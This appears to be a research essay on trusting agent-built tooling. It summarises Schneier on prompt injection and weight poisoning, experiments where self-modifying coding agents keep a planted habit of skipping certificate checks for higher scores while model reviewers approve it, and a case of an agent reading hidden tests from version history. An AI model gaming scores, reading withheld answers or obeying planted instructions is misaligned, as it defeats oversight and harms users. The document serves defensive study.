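Part of the argument does depend on malice. An accident will hardly ever produce code that recognises two particular programs and copies itself into one of them. Thompson also hid his code by making it do nothing when a user asked the compiler to print its intermediate output, where the extra lines would have been visible. An accidental bug isn't designed to escape notice, so ordinary tests have a better chance of finding it.

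An accidental fault can also persist in a compiler after it has disappeared from the source code. Suppose the programmer who added the vertical tab had typed 12 instead of 11, installed the compiler, and then replaced the number with `\v`. The source would look correct, but every later version would turn a vertical tab into character 12, which starts a new page.

Compiler developers often test a compiler by having it compile itself repeatedly and checking that the results stop changing. Wheeler notes that this test catches many accidental errors but can pass when the compiler is wrong. A compiler with the mistyped number would pass, because every generation repeats the number exactly. Diverse double-compiling would catch the mistake, provided that `other` had the correct value, 11.

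Something similar happened to Thompson. His self-copying code accidentally added an extra byte to the compiler at each generation, and the other group noticed the growth. Wheeler also found that diverse double-compiling could expose an ordinary defect, which made tcc, a small C compiler, mishandle certain 8-bit values when compiling itself.

The central conclusion therefore also holds for accidents. Clean source code proves little if the tool that processes it is faulty, and running the same tool again will not reveal the fault. A second compiler is excellent protection against an attacker, who would have to corrupt both, but it protects less well against a mistake that two programmers would both naturally make.

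In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler addressed this finding by arguing that diverse double-compiling is meant to detect a self-reproducing change, which two compilers would almost never share by accident, and that it only requires the compiler's own source to be compiled correctly.

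That reply works for compilers but not for the permission check. The check has to be right about every command anyone might run, and its most likely faults are simple mistakes that many programmers would make. Models trained on much of the same public code may well make them too, so agreement between two models is far weaker evidence than a match between `stage2` and `cc`.

### Schneier's argument about agents

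Deliberate attacks still happen. In 2009 a virus called Induc infected installations of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they compiled. Agents give attackers another way in, and *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) applies Thompson's argument to it directly. An agent works in a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA" of the title), and in each round it may read text that an attacker wrote.

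An agent fixing a bug might open a web page on which somebody has planted an instruction to send out the company's passwords. The model receives this page and its genuine instructions as one stream of text, and according to Raghavan and Schneier, nothing in current models marks which words have authority. If the agent later summarises its work for the next session, the summary may include the planted instruction. Raghavan and Schneier write that "poisoned states generate poisoned outputs, which poison future states," a loop that reminds them of Thompson. Deleting the agent's memory would remove the instruction, along with everything useful in it.

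They extend the point to the weights. An attacker can plant text where developers will collect it for training and exploit the resulting weakness years later. The compromise is then "frozen in the model", and they argue that further training tends to preserve it. People can read an agent's saved memory and delete the bad part, but they can't do the same with the weights.

Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an AI system cannot verify its own integrity, because it would use the same corrupted mechanisms to do so. This seems right about roots of trust, since a model's assurance that it is sound adds no independent evidence. But they also claim that an agent cannot be both capable and secure if AI does the checking. Their essay offers no measurements to support this, and the claim is too strong for accidental faults. A reviewing model may miss some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote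 the code and still catch others, as Anthropic's retrospective analysis of Claude as a code reviewer suggests. Such a reviewer can be useful without being the root of trust.

In *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and "trusting trust"*, the programmer Herb Sutter uses Schneier's writing to explain a personal rule about changes that agents propose. Sutter is comfortable letting agents generate tests in bulk, but will not commit other code until Sutter or a trusted expert has reviewed it in detail and fully understands it. This rule is sensible for an ordinary product, but it is too lenient on tests for the tooling that oversight depends on, because those tests help decide which later changes are accepted. Sutter does want some review of test code, but for a different reason, which is that it runs in the developer's own environment.

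### A seed for agent-built tooling

If the model cannot be the root of trust, the whole harness is a poor substitute, because it is large and the agent keeps changing it. The compiler methods suggest starting from something small that a person can read in full and that the agent has no part in rebuilding.

In the invented company, a good starting point is a short program that compares the agent's action log with the operating system's record of which commands ran. People would write this program and keep it short enough to read in one sitting. The operating system's record is useful because the agent's code does not produce it. If the action log had cut off a long line before the deletion at its end, the operating system's record would still include the deletion, and the program would report the difference.

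Once engineers know that the log is complete, they can test the monitor by searching the log for dangerous commands that raised no alarm. The tested monitor then helps them judge the permission check. The company would start with the smallest piece and work outwards, as Guix does.

Its chain would be weaker than Guix's, though, because every step in Guix is a translation that anyone can repeat. A monitor can have a complete log and still misjudge danger, so the engineers need new evidence at each step and again whenever the agent rewrites a component. It also helps to keep the last version of each tool that people reviewed properly, for much the same reason that Go keeps a path back to Go 1.4. The engineers can then restart from those versions if they lose confidence in everything the agent has built since.

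## Testing whether a flaw passes from one version of an agent to the next

People who keep an older, reviewed version of a coding agent can also give it and its latest descendant the same work and count the unsafe results from each. If only the descendant's work is unsafe, something went wrong during self-modification. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno published an experiment of this kind on three self-modifying agents that other researchers had built.

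The flaw they followed was a skipped identity check. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, the site presents a certificate, a signed document showing that it is the site the program asked for. Code that skips the check will accept an impostor, so somebody who controls the network can read or alter the traffic. Nothing looks wrong in ordinary use because the page still arrives. Skipping the check is a bad default, though programmers sometimes have good reason to do it, such as when they connect to their own test machine.

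### Faulty practice, neutral work

Roesner and Kohno had each agent practise on coding tasks between versions. Some agents got a faulty set, on which skipping the check raised the score, and the others got a matching clean set. The models' weights never changed. After 4 to 12 generations, they had the evolved agents solve each of ten new, neutral tasks three times. These tasks did not mention security and involved ordinary public websites, where the check works normally.

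The Darwin Gödel Machine changed itself mainly by writing new tools. SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) and Hyperagents instead rewrote the instructions that their harnesses give the model. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions skipped the check in each run.

| System | Model | After faulty tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
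| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | No runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | No runs |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

All 30 solutions in a run come from one evolved agent, so it makes more sense to count runs than solutions. In SICA and Hyperagents, all five runs with faulty practice tasks ended with an agent that skipped the check every time, and none of the four runs with clean practice tasks did. If the practice tasks had made no difference, the probability of this split would be 1 in 126.

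The habit also carried over into larger jobs, such as installing a software package, where the web connection was a minor detail. In every version of this test, the contaminated agents skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 solutions, while the seed agents (the versions before any self-modification) never skipped it.

The modified Darwin Gödel Machine gave mixed results. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced a tool that skipped the certificate check by default, but the agent never used it on the neutral tasks. Anyone who tested only the agent's output would have missed a faulty tool that a later version might start using. One of the Hyperagents runs added an instruction that the agent "may need to handle SSL certificates", followed by code that turned the check off. A reader might have let such mild wording through, but the agent then skipped the check in all 30 solutions. An assessor therefore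 has to both read the harness and test what the agent writes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the flaw in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, where it wrote one tool that searched for the right certificates and another that skipped the check only on request. But it did not resist the flaw at all in SICA or Hyperagents. A model's good result in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

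### Limits of the experiment

The 30-out-of-30 result does not estimate how often flaws spread, because Roesner and Kohno started with five kinds of flaw and pursued only the two that looked most promising in preliminary tests. The other flaw they pursued, a hidden backdoor, mostly failed to spread, appearing in 12 of 30 solutions in one run and in none in the other runs. They later used what they had learned to choose two more flaws. The first, skipping the signature check on login tokens, appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system. The second, an unsafe way of loading configuration files, appeared in 9 to 30 of 30, though two of the three systems ended up with a milder form of it.

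Each combination of system, model and practice set had only one or two runs. Every task in the faulty set pushed towards the same flaw, and nobody knows what would happen if a few such tasks were mixed in with hundreds of ordinary ones. The strongest model tested dates from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The flaw did not spread in the Darwin Gödel Machine until Roesner and Kohno rewrote its prompt to encourage the kind of tool that could carry it. The original prompt asks for general improvements and discourages fixes that suit only particular tasks, and in early trials the agent never wrote such a tool. The system's designers had wanted to stop the agent from tailoring itself to its practice tasks, and they seem to have gained some security by accident. SICA and Hyperagents have more open-ended prompts and did not need this change.

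### What the reviewers did

In SICA, three model reviewers, each with a different prompt, read every proposed change before it takes effect. This safeguard should have helped, but in the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed making the skipped check "universal and unconditional". They raised objections about complexity and testing, but not security.

In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that proposes changes itself flagged the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it to special cases. In response, the reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the bad instruction survived to the final version. Nothing the harness sent the reviewers mentioned security, and the bad instruction earned the agent its score.

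Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, also running Qwen3.5-397B, and told it to veto any proposal that raised a security problem. In the first generation, this reviewer approved the change, reasoning that it applied only to test environments and that the agent would fail there without it. Half of the solutions to the neutral tasks were then unsafe. In the second generation, the reviewer blocked the change, objecting that it traded security for a better score, and all the solutions after that were safe.

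This was a single run, so it doesn't show how reliable such a reviewer would be. The reviewer also insisted on a compromise that was not very good: the agent should try the connection with the certificate check first, then connect without the check if that failed. An impostor's certificate would make the first attempt fail, so code that followed this rule literally would accept the impostor on the second attempt.

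### Getting the flaw out again

To test whether more practice would remove the flaw, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue modifying itself with four different sets of tasks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were unsafe afterwards.

| Further practice | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine (Qwen3.5-397B) | SICA (Qwen3.5-397B) | Hyperagents (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
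|---|---|---|---|
| The same faulty tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security test | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks did not remove the bad instruction because code that skips the check still passes them, and selection by score removes only what lowers the score. Similarly, Thompson's compiler kept its backdoor however often people recompiled it from clean source.

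The failure of the general security test is more worrying, because Roesner and Kohno had added a task to it specifically for this flaw. The task didn't mention HTTPS, and about half the time the agent solved it without using the faulty part of its harness. SICA's agent got full marks on the test but still skipped the check in all 30 neutral solutions. Passing a security test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave elsewhere if its behavior changes with the wording of the task.

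Only tasks written with detailed knowledge of the flaw made much difference. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA narrowed it to special cases, which made all 30 solutions safe but left the instruction in the harness. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a second, safe tool but kept the faulty one and still sometimes used it.

Someone who knows that much about the flaw could also delete the instruction by hand or go back to the seed agent, and either would be quicker than designing new practice tasks. But neither would repair the code the agent wrote while it had the flaw. If the agent had built a monitor that fetched its settings over an unchecked connection, that monitor would remain unsafe until someone fixed it.

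### Safety decline with no attacker

In these experiments, the experimenters supplied bad practice tasks. The eight runs on clean tasks produced no unsafe solutions, which is some evidence that this flaw doesn't appear by itself within a few generations. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, also planted harmful tasks, and found that the saved procedures carried harm into later, harmless work in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method. These results show that flaws can persist, but as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, they don't establish how often agents get worse when nobody interferes. Other researchers have studied that directly.

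*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an early systematic study, let a coding agent summarise lessons from its own work on software bugs and consult them later. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons as references and not as rules raised this only to 66.9%. The study also found that agents which wrote and reused their own tools acted unsafely in 65.5% of test cases. That figure alone doesn't show that reuse made the agents less safe, since an agent that wrote each tool afresh might make the same mistakes.

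Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the better-controlled evidence on memory in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored experience from harmless tasks only, yet all seven models tested then carried out more harmful requests than before. On one test of web-browsing agents, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. To check whether a longer prompt alone could explain the rise, they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, and the share was 38%. The rise therefore came from the content of the memories. Most of them recorded how to complete a task, and hardly any recorded when to stop. The agents did not recover with further experience.

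Both studies measure the decline partly by making harmful requests, which are not much like an engineer asking for a permission check. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary work. It has personal-assistant agents revise their own instructions, memory or tools in response to everyday feedback, such as pressure to be more complete, and then compares each agent with an unchanged twin. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to, when it should have hidden them by default. This was unintended, and is much the same kind of mistake as the loosened permission check.

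In their headline result, the evolving agents had 316 safety failures in 720 tests and the twins had none. This overstates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the evolving agent would fail and its twin would pass. Across every candidate test they tried, which is a fairer comparison, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). Even these candidates came from a search for failures, so the gap in normal use could be smaller. The evolving agents also completed more of the 720 tasks, 47% compared with 36%, which is why someone might keep the changes.

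A flaw can also stay hidden until something outside the agent changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, started with programs that correctly checked permission before every protected action and had models make them more efficient. One natural way to do this is to store the result of a check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changes. This passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let permission depend on a grant from another person, who could withdraw it without changing the user's token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now allowed actions they should have blocked. The original programs still worked correctly because they checked permission every time.

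In another part of the study, the system stored old versions with their scores and ran the highest scorer. In 22 of 48 histories, it kept choosing an unsafe program because it relied on scores from before the rule changed, although the archive always contained a correct program. Re-running the tests on the stored programs fixed all 22 cases on the original tests, but 3 of the 48 histories still failed on independently composed tests. The system also kept the current program whenever every new proposal failed its tests, even if the current program had failed too. Falling back to the original program instead restored safety in all 14 such cases.

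These studies differ too much in their agents and tests to give one rate of decline. They all show that self-modification can make an agent less safe without an attacker, even while its task score rises. This decline in safety isn't inevitable, however. *PRECEPT* (2026) describes a method in which agents modify themselves to write more secure code. It counts code as secure only if it also works, since a program that rejects every input would pass any security test.

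### Running the test on a company's own agent

The company from the permission-check story could run the basic comparison in a few days. It would freeze the seed agent and the current one, give both the same model, and ask each to write, say, ten small programs that filter commands. Neither agent should have practised on these tasks, and the wording of the tasks should vary because wording mattered so much in the general security test. People would then test each filter on a set of command lines, including one that lists some files and then deletes them, and count how many filters let the deletion through.

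Thirty solutions are enough to find a habit like the one in SICA, but not enough to reliably find an occasional lapse. If an evolved agent wrote unsafe code 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, a test of 30 attempts would miss the flaw about 4% of the time. If it wrote unsafe code 2% of the time, the test would miss the flaw more than half the time. This is another reason to read the changes to the harness as well. In the personal-assistant study, Das and colleagues traced many failures to rules containing words such as "always" or "default", which had overridden an earlier safety instruction. A reviewer can search the changes for such words in minutes.

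Testers need to compare each new version with the seed, not only with its predecessor. *PRECEPT* allows an agent's score for working code to fall at most three points below the unmodified agent's. If the limit were instead three points below the previous version's score, the score could fall 30 points over ten versions without breaking the rule.

Averages can hide a bad run too. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze agents after each update and retested an earlier skill on simulated trading tasks. A minority of runs accounted for most of the loss in that skill. The same may be true of safety, so a company that evolves several agents from one seed should check the worst agent's results as well as the average.

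The comparison also depends on the agent not having seen the answers. In early trials with Hyperagents, Roesner and Kohno noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5 searching the version history of its task folder and finding the hidden tests and reference solutions there. They removed the history from their own experiments, found the same leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and reported it to the Hyperagents researchers, who confirmed it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend removing both the history and network access. They also suggest checking the logs for commands that read the history, and watching for a wide gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests.

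Two versions of an agent can get the same score while behaving differently. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two changes that each get an agent across a simple grid world in the same number of steps and with the same score, but one route knocks something over on the way. The method looks for an alternative that scores exactly the same as the proposed change, runs both from the same starting point and has a model judge which behaved less safely. Over ten generations in these small worlds, the share of runs that got worse at some point fell from 30.39% to 0.43%. Real software is harder to replay exactly, but engineers can do something similar by reading two agents' solutions side by side.

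After a repair, the company should rerun the whole comparison with the tasks that exposed the flaw and some new ones, because the repair may only have narrowed the bad instruction, as in SICA. The company should also rerun the tests when permissions or other outside rules change, including on any old version it plans to fall back on.

Sometimes the sensible fix is to drop the evolved harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with simpler methods, such as giving an unmodified agent more attempts within the same computing budget. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, evolution did no better than the simpler methods, and its gains carried over poorly to new tasks. It did help on some games when the harness was evolved for the specific task. A company that finds no gain on held-out tasks can return to the seed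 agent and lose very little.

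## Estimating how many defects AI-written tooling contains

Comparing an evolved agent with its seed works for flaws that somebody has thought to test for, but most faults in a codebase are ones nobody is looking for yet. Anyone deciding how far to trust self-built tooling needs a rough estimate of their number. Researchers have counted defects in AI-written code many times, and their results range from fewer than in human code to several times as many, partly because they count different things.

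### What a study counts as a defect

Common measures of defects would give different counts for the faulty permission check, which allowed a deletion if the line began with a harmless command. The count of failed tests would be zero because the tests passed. Static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, would probably find nothing either, because the code is valid and tidy. A vulnerability scan is often static analysis with a list of known security mistakes, and this mistake is unlikely to be on the list. A count of reverts (removals of merged changes) would include the defect if somebody traced a lost file to the new check and removed the check. A count of incidents would include it once a customer complained.

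By contrast, an unused variable produces one warning and adds nothing to the other measures. A study that counts warnings could therefore rate code with an unused variable as worse than the code that deletes people's files. Most of these measures miss silent failures, which do the most harm to oversight.

Comparisons of defect rates also depend on whether faults are counted per function or per line. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human and AI code in Python, Java and C, and found that every model wrote functions with roughly half as many lines as people's. If a person's function and a model's function half as long each contain one fault, the defect rate per function is the same, but the model's rate per line is twice as high.

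### Human and AI code side by side

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, made one of the largest direct comparisons. They took about 507,000 functions that people had published on GitHub and had three models write each function from its description. They then ran the same static analysers over all four versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one problem.

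| | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, any defect | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Python, any vulnerability | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, any defect | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Java, any vulnerability | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

The models produced more functions with vulnerabilities than people did in every comparison, though the gap was negligible for Qwen in Python. Ordinary defects showed no such pattern, since Qwen did worst of all in Python and best of all in Java.

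Some of the human defects are also doubtful. One rule, which forbids using parts of a program that its author has marked as internal, produced 47% of the warnings about human Python code. Programmers on open-source projects often break this rule on purpose. Without those warnings, the human total falls from about 429,000 to 227,000, which is close to ChatGPT's 185,000.

The study is better evidence about the measures than about current agents, because its ChatGPT model dates from April 2023 and all three models wrote isolated functions without seeing the rest of the project. Research lags far behind current agents. Only one of the studies covered by *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) includes Claude Code.

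The gap seems to be smaller in real projects. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and extracted 42,792 functions and similar pieces of code. They matched these with human code of similar length from the same projects, written before the first sign of AI use there. They found only small differences across more than 50 measures of the code itself, which they attributed to developers using AI carefully. That is plausible for this sample, but programmers who label AI-generated code are probably more careful than those who don't.

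*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports the results most favourable to agents. For each bug fixed by a person, Khosravani and Mockus checked who had made the previous change to the same file. If an agent's changes were as likely as any others to cause bugs, its share of these previous changes would roughly match its share of all changes. Claude Code's share of the previous changes was only a third of its share of all changes. For two other agents, the ratio was about four-tenths (OpenHands) and just over half (Aider). Developers also reverted Claude Code's changes less often than human ones.

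This is evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with bugs, but it is coarse. It counts only the fixes that people made, so it leaves out any bug that a developer hands back to the agent that caused it. Agents may also work on different kinds of files than people do.

The same study shows why any "human" comparison group may include AI-written code. Claude Code sometimes signs its work with its own account, and most studies of adoption look for such accounts. Searching for the account found only 3.3% of the Claude Code changes that Khosravani and Mockus identified by combining several methods. A study that relied on this search alone would have counted the rest as human code. Mao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking their human code from before each project began using AI.

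Two widely quoted figures are much less favourable. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) summarises both and warns that they come from companies that sell products in this market. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 320 pull requests co-written by AI with 150 written only by people, and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI group. Faros AI followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use, and found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

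Incidents are the measure closest to actual harm, so the Faros figure would be important if it were reliable. Part of the rise may come from counting incidents per pull request, since agents' pull requests in the same data were 51% larger on average, but size alone wouldn't explain a tripling. The bigger weakness is that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed on those teams.

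### What happens as the code builds up

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) dealt with that weakness by adding a comparison group. It compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The method subtracts the change in the non-adopting projects from the change in the adopting projects over the same months, which removes trends that affected both groups.

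In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted. The analysis adjusts for project size, so the extra warnings were not just a result of having more code. The adoptions date from January 2024 to March 2025, and many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the figures measure the effect of adding an early Cursor agent to ordinary practice.

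In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after each of 302,579 changes that carried an AI tool's signature, in 6,299 projects. They found that 9.1% of the changes introduced at least one issue. Nearly nine-tenths of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Errors that could make the program fail made up 6.0%, and security issues 4.7%. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about one in seven flagged issues was a false alarm.

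AI-written changes removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed. Of all the issues they introduced, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. These figures have no human comparison group, so they can't show whether people would have done better.

The most common code smell in the study, with more than 41,000 cases found by Liu and colleagues, is code that catches every possible error and carries on. This is worse in tooling than elsewhere. In a monitor, it might mean that an alarm fails to go out and nothing records the failure, while on a web page it might mean a missing picture. The study also left out tests and configuration files, which are a large part of the tooling that oversight depends on.

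Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, come closest to the situation of an agent that maintains its own tools. They gave agents 36 programming problems, each split into between three and eight steps. At every step the agent received new requirements and had to extend the code it had written earlier, without seeing the tests. Besides correctness, the benchmark measures "erosion", the tendency of complexity to pile up in a few functions. Each function has a mass of

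C × √L,

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten small ones with 3 paths and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 90 between them, so erosion is 200/290, or 69%.

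That is about the average for the agents, 68%, compared with 34% in 473 human Python projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects, so human code decays too, but more slowly. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. A permission check in a function that long is hard to review, even if correct.

Correctness also suffered. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the steps. Across all models, the pass rate on error-handling tests fell from 80.1% at the first step to 62.2% at the last. When agents were told to avoid sloppy code, their code started out much cleaner, but in most cases it still got worse over later steps.

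These runs were harsher than normal practice because nobody reviewed the code or tidied it between steps, and the agents started each step with no memory of the previous conversation. Newer models may also do better. But the conditions are close to those of an internal tool that an agent keeps extending and whose code nobody reads, such as the progress display in the invented company's table.

### Bugs in the coding agents themselves

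Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Claude Code's bugs are therefore some of the most direct evidence available on self-built tooling.

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 user-reported bugs in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, using reports closed by December 2025. About two-thirds stopped a feature from working properly. Most of the bugs were of kinds found in any complicated software. The most common causes were faulty connections to other services (21.4%) and problems with configuration and setup (15.9%), while the model's behaviour caused only 10%.

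The total is weak evidence of quality because it depends on how many people use each tool and how diligently the developers close reports. The study has no comparison with human-written tools, and it doesn't establish who wrote each faulty line.

The 160 bugs involving permissions and security are more informative. In 133 of them, the user or the tool had too few rights, or a security restriction blocked an action. The other 27 concerned mishandled sensitive data, misuse of administrator rights or badly defined roles. Users seldom notice, let alone report, a check that lets too much through, so these counts don't show that the tools are usually too strict.

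Anthropic has described three faults in detail. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Fortune (2026) quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
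- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool went on clearing it at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

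Only the 26 March change contained a coding error. The 4 March change was a deliberate choice that turned out badly, and the 16 April change added an instruction in plain English. A study of code defects would count at most one of these changes, although all three made the agent worse at its job.

The coding error got past human reviewers, automated reviewers, several kinds of test and the company's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction about short messages passed several weeks of internal testing, and its effect showed only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations and the score on one fell by 3%. Users noticed that something was wrong before the company did.

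Anthropic does not say whether a person or Claude wrote the faulty change, so the episode can't show that AI authorship caused the fault, but several layers of checking can evidently miss the same one. The episode also suggests that faults could multiply, because a defect in a coding agent makes it write worse code, and this agent writes most of its own code. The extent of any such effect here is unknown, partly because some of Anthropic's staff were using a different build from the public one.

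### The claim that Claude's code has reached parity

Anthropic views its AI-written code more favourably than most of these studies would suggest. In *When AI builds itself*, the company distinguishes code that works from code that another engineer can understand and build on. Many of its staff, though not all, believe that in the second respect Claude's code was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company expects Claude's code to be better than human code within the year.

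These engineers read far more AI-written code than most people do, and they were using stronger models than most of the studies tested, so their view deserves some weight. But it is still an opinion, and their employer sells the model. Better evidence would come from having reviewers score changes without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them, then counting the faults found later in each group.

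Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly completed the task without needing correction. The session that produced the faulty permission check would probably have counted as a success, because the engineer accepted the change without asking for further changes.

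Parity is consistent with the steep decline in *SlopCodeBench*, where nobody looked at the code between steps. At Anthropic, engineers direct the work and a Claude reviewer reads every change, so the staff are judging the code that results from this process.

Even if AI-written code is as reliable as human-written code, the volume of it is a problem. If defects per line have stayed the same since 2024, the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer has brought eight times as many defects. Checks that used to catch, say, 90% of defects would now have to catch 98.75% for the same number to get through.

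### How escaped defects could compound

If each development cycle introduces 100 defects and the checks catch 90% of them, ten escape per cycle and 100 escape over ten cycles.

Now suppose that some of the escaped defects are in the checks themselves, and that the catch rate falls by one percentage point per cycle as a result. Ten defects escape in the first cycle, 11 in the second, and 19 in the tenth, when the checks catch only 81%. The total over the ten cycles is 145. The agent's coding hasn't changed, so the extra 45 come entirely from weaker checking.

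A steady fall of one point per cycle is a simplification, because the catch rate should fall faster as escaped defects accumulate. If each escaped defect still in the code lowers the catch rate by a tenth of a point, the 10 that escape in the first cycle lower it by one point, as before, but the 11 that escape in the second lower it by a further 1.1. After n cycles, the code contains 100 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) escaped defects, which is about 159 after ten cycles and 573 after twenty.

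Repairs change the result more than anything else. Feedback adds 10% to the backlog in each cycle, but if people or agents also find and fix 20% of the remaining escaped defects each cycle, the backlog levels off at 100 instead of growing without limit.

| Escaped defects still in the code after | 5 cycles | 10 cycles | 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate stays at 90% | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Catch rate falls one point per cycle | 60 | 145 | 390 |
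| Each remaining defect lowers the catch rate by 0.1 points | 61 | 159 | 573 |
| The same, with a fifth of the backlog fixed per cycle | 41 | 65 | 88 |

After five cycles the two rows with weakening checks and no repairs are almost identical, and neither is far above the row with a constant catch rate. A company could be on any of these three paths for some time without being able to tell which. The catch rate could also rise. If better reviewing models raised it by one point per cycle, only 55 defects would escape in ten cycles.

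### Evidence for the feedback, and against it

None of the studies described here tracked a catch rate over successive cycles, so the numbers in the example are assumptions. In projects that adopted Cursor, He and colleagues found a self-reinforcing loop in which extra warnings and complexity slowed later work, but they did not show that it weakened anyone's checks. Faros AI did report a sign of weaker checking, a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged with no review. Osmani attributed this to reviewers being unable to keep up with the volume, not to faults in the checking tools.

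A company can test for the feedback directly by planting known faults in its code, then planting equally difficult ones ten cycles later. If the catch rate has fallen from 90%, the company can run the later faults through the old, reviewed versions of the checks. If the old versions still catch 90%, the tools have deteriorated. If they also do badly, something else is the cause, perhaps that the code has become more tangled.

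Comparing neighbouring cycles is impractical because, by the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 90% catch rate from 89% would take nearly 15,000 planted faults in each cycle. The gap between the first and tenth cycles, 90% versus 81%, can be detected with about 240 in each.

Planted faults also help estimate how many defects the tooling contains. Suppose the checks catch 18 of 20 planted faults and also find 45 real ones. If they catch real faults at the same 90% rate, the tooling had about 50, and about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because people plant the kinds of fault they can think of, which their checks are also most likely to catch. The 90% rate is also rough, because it is based on only 20 planted faults.

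There is also some evidence that AI can find and fix defects. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. The company later ran its automated reviewer on the change that had made Claude Code forgetful, a bug that every earlier check had missed. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but only with access to the related codebases, and the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. A test on one known bug doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise in daily use.

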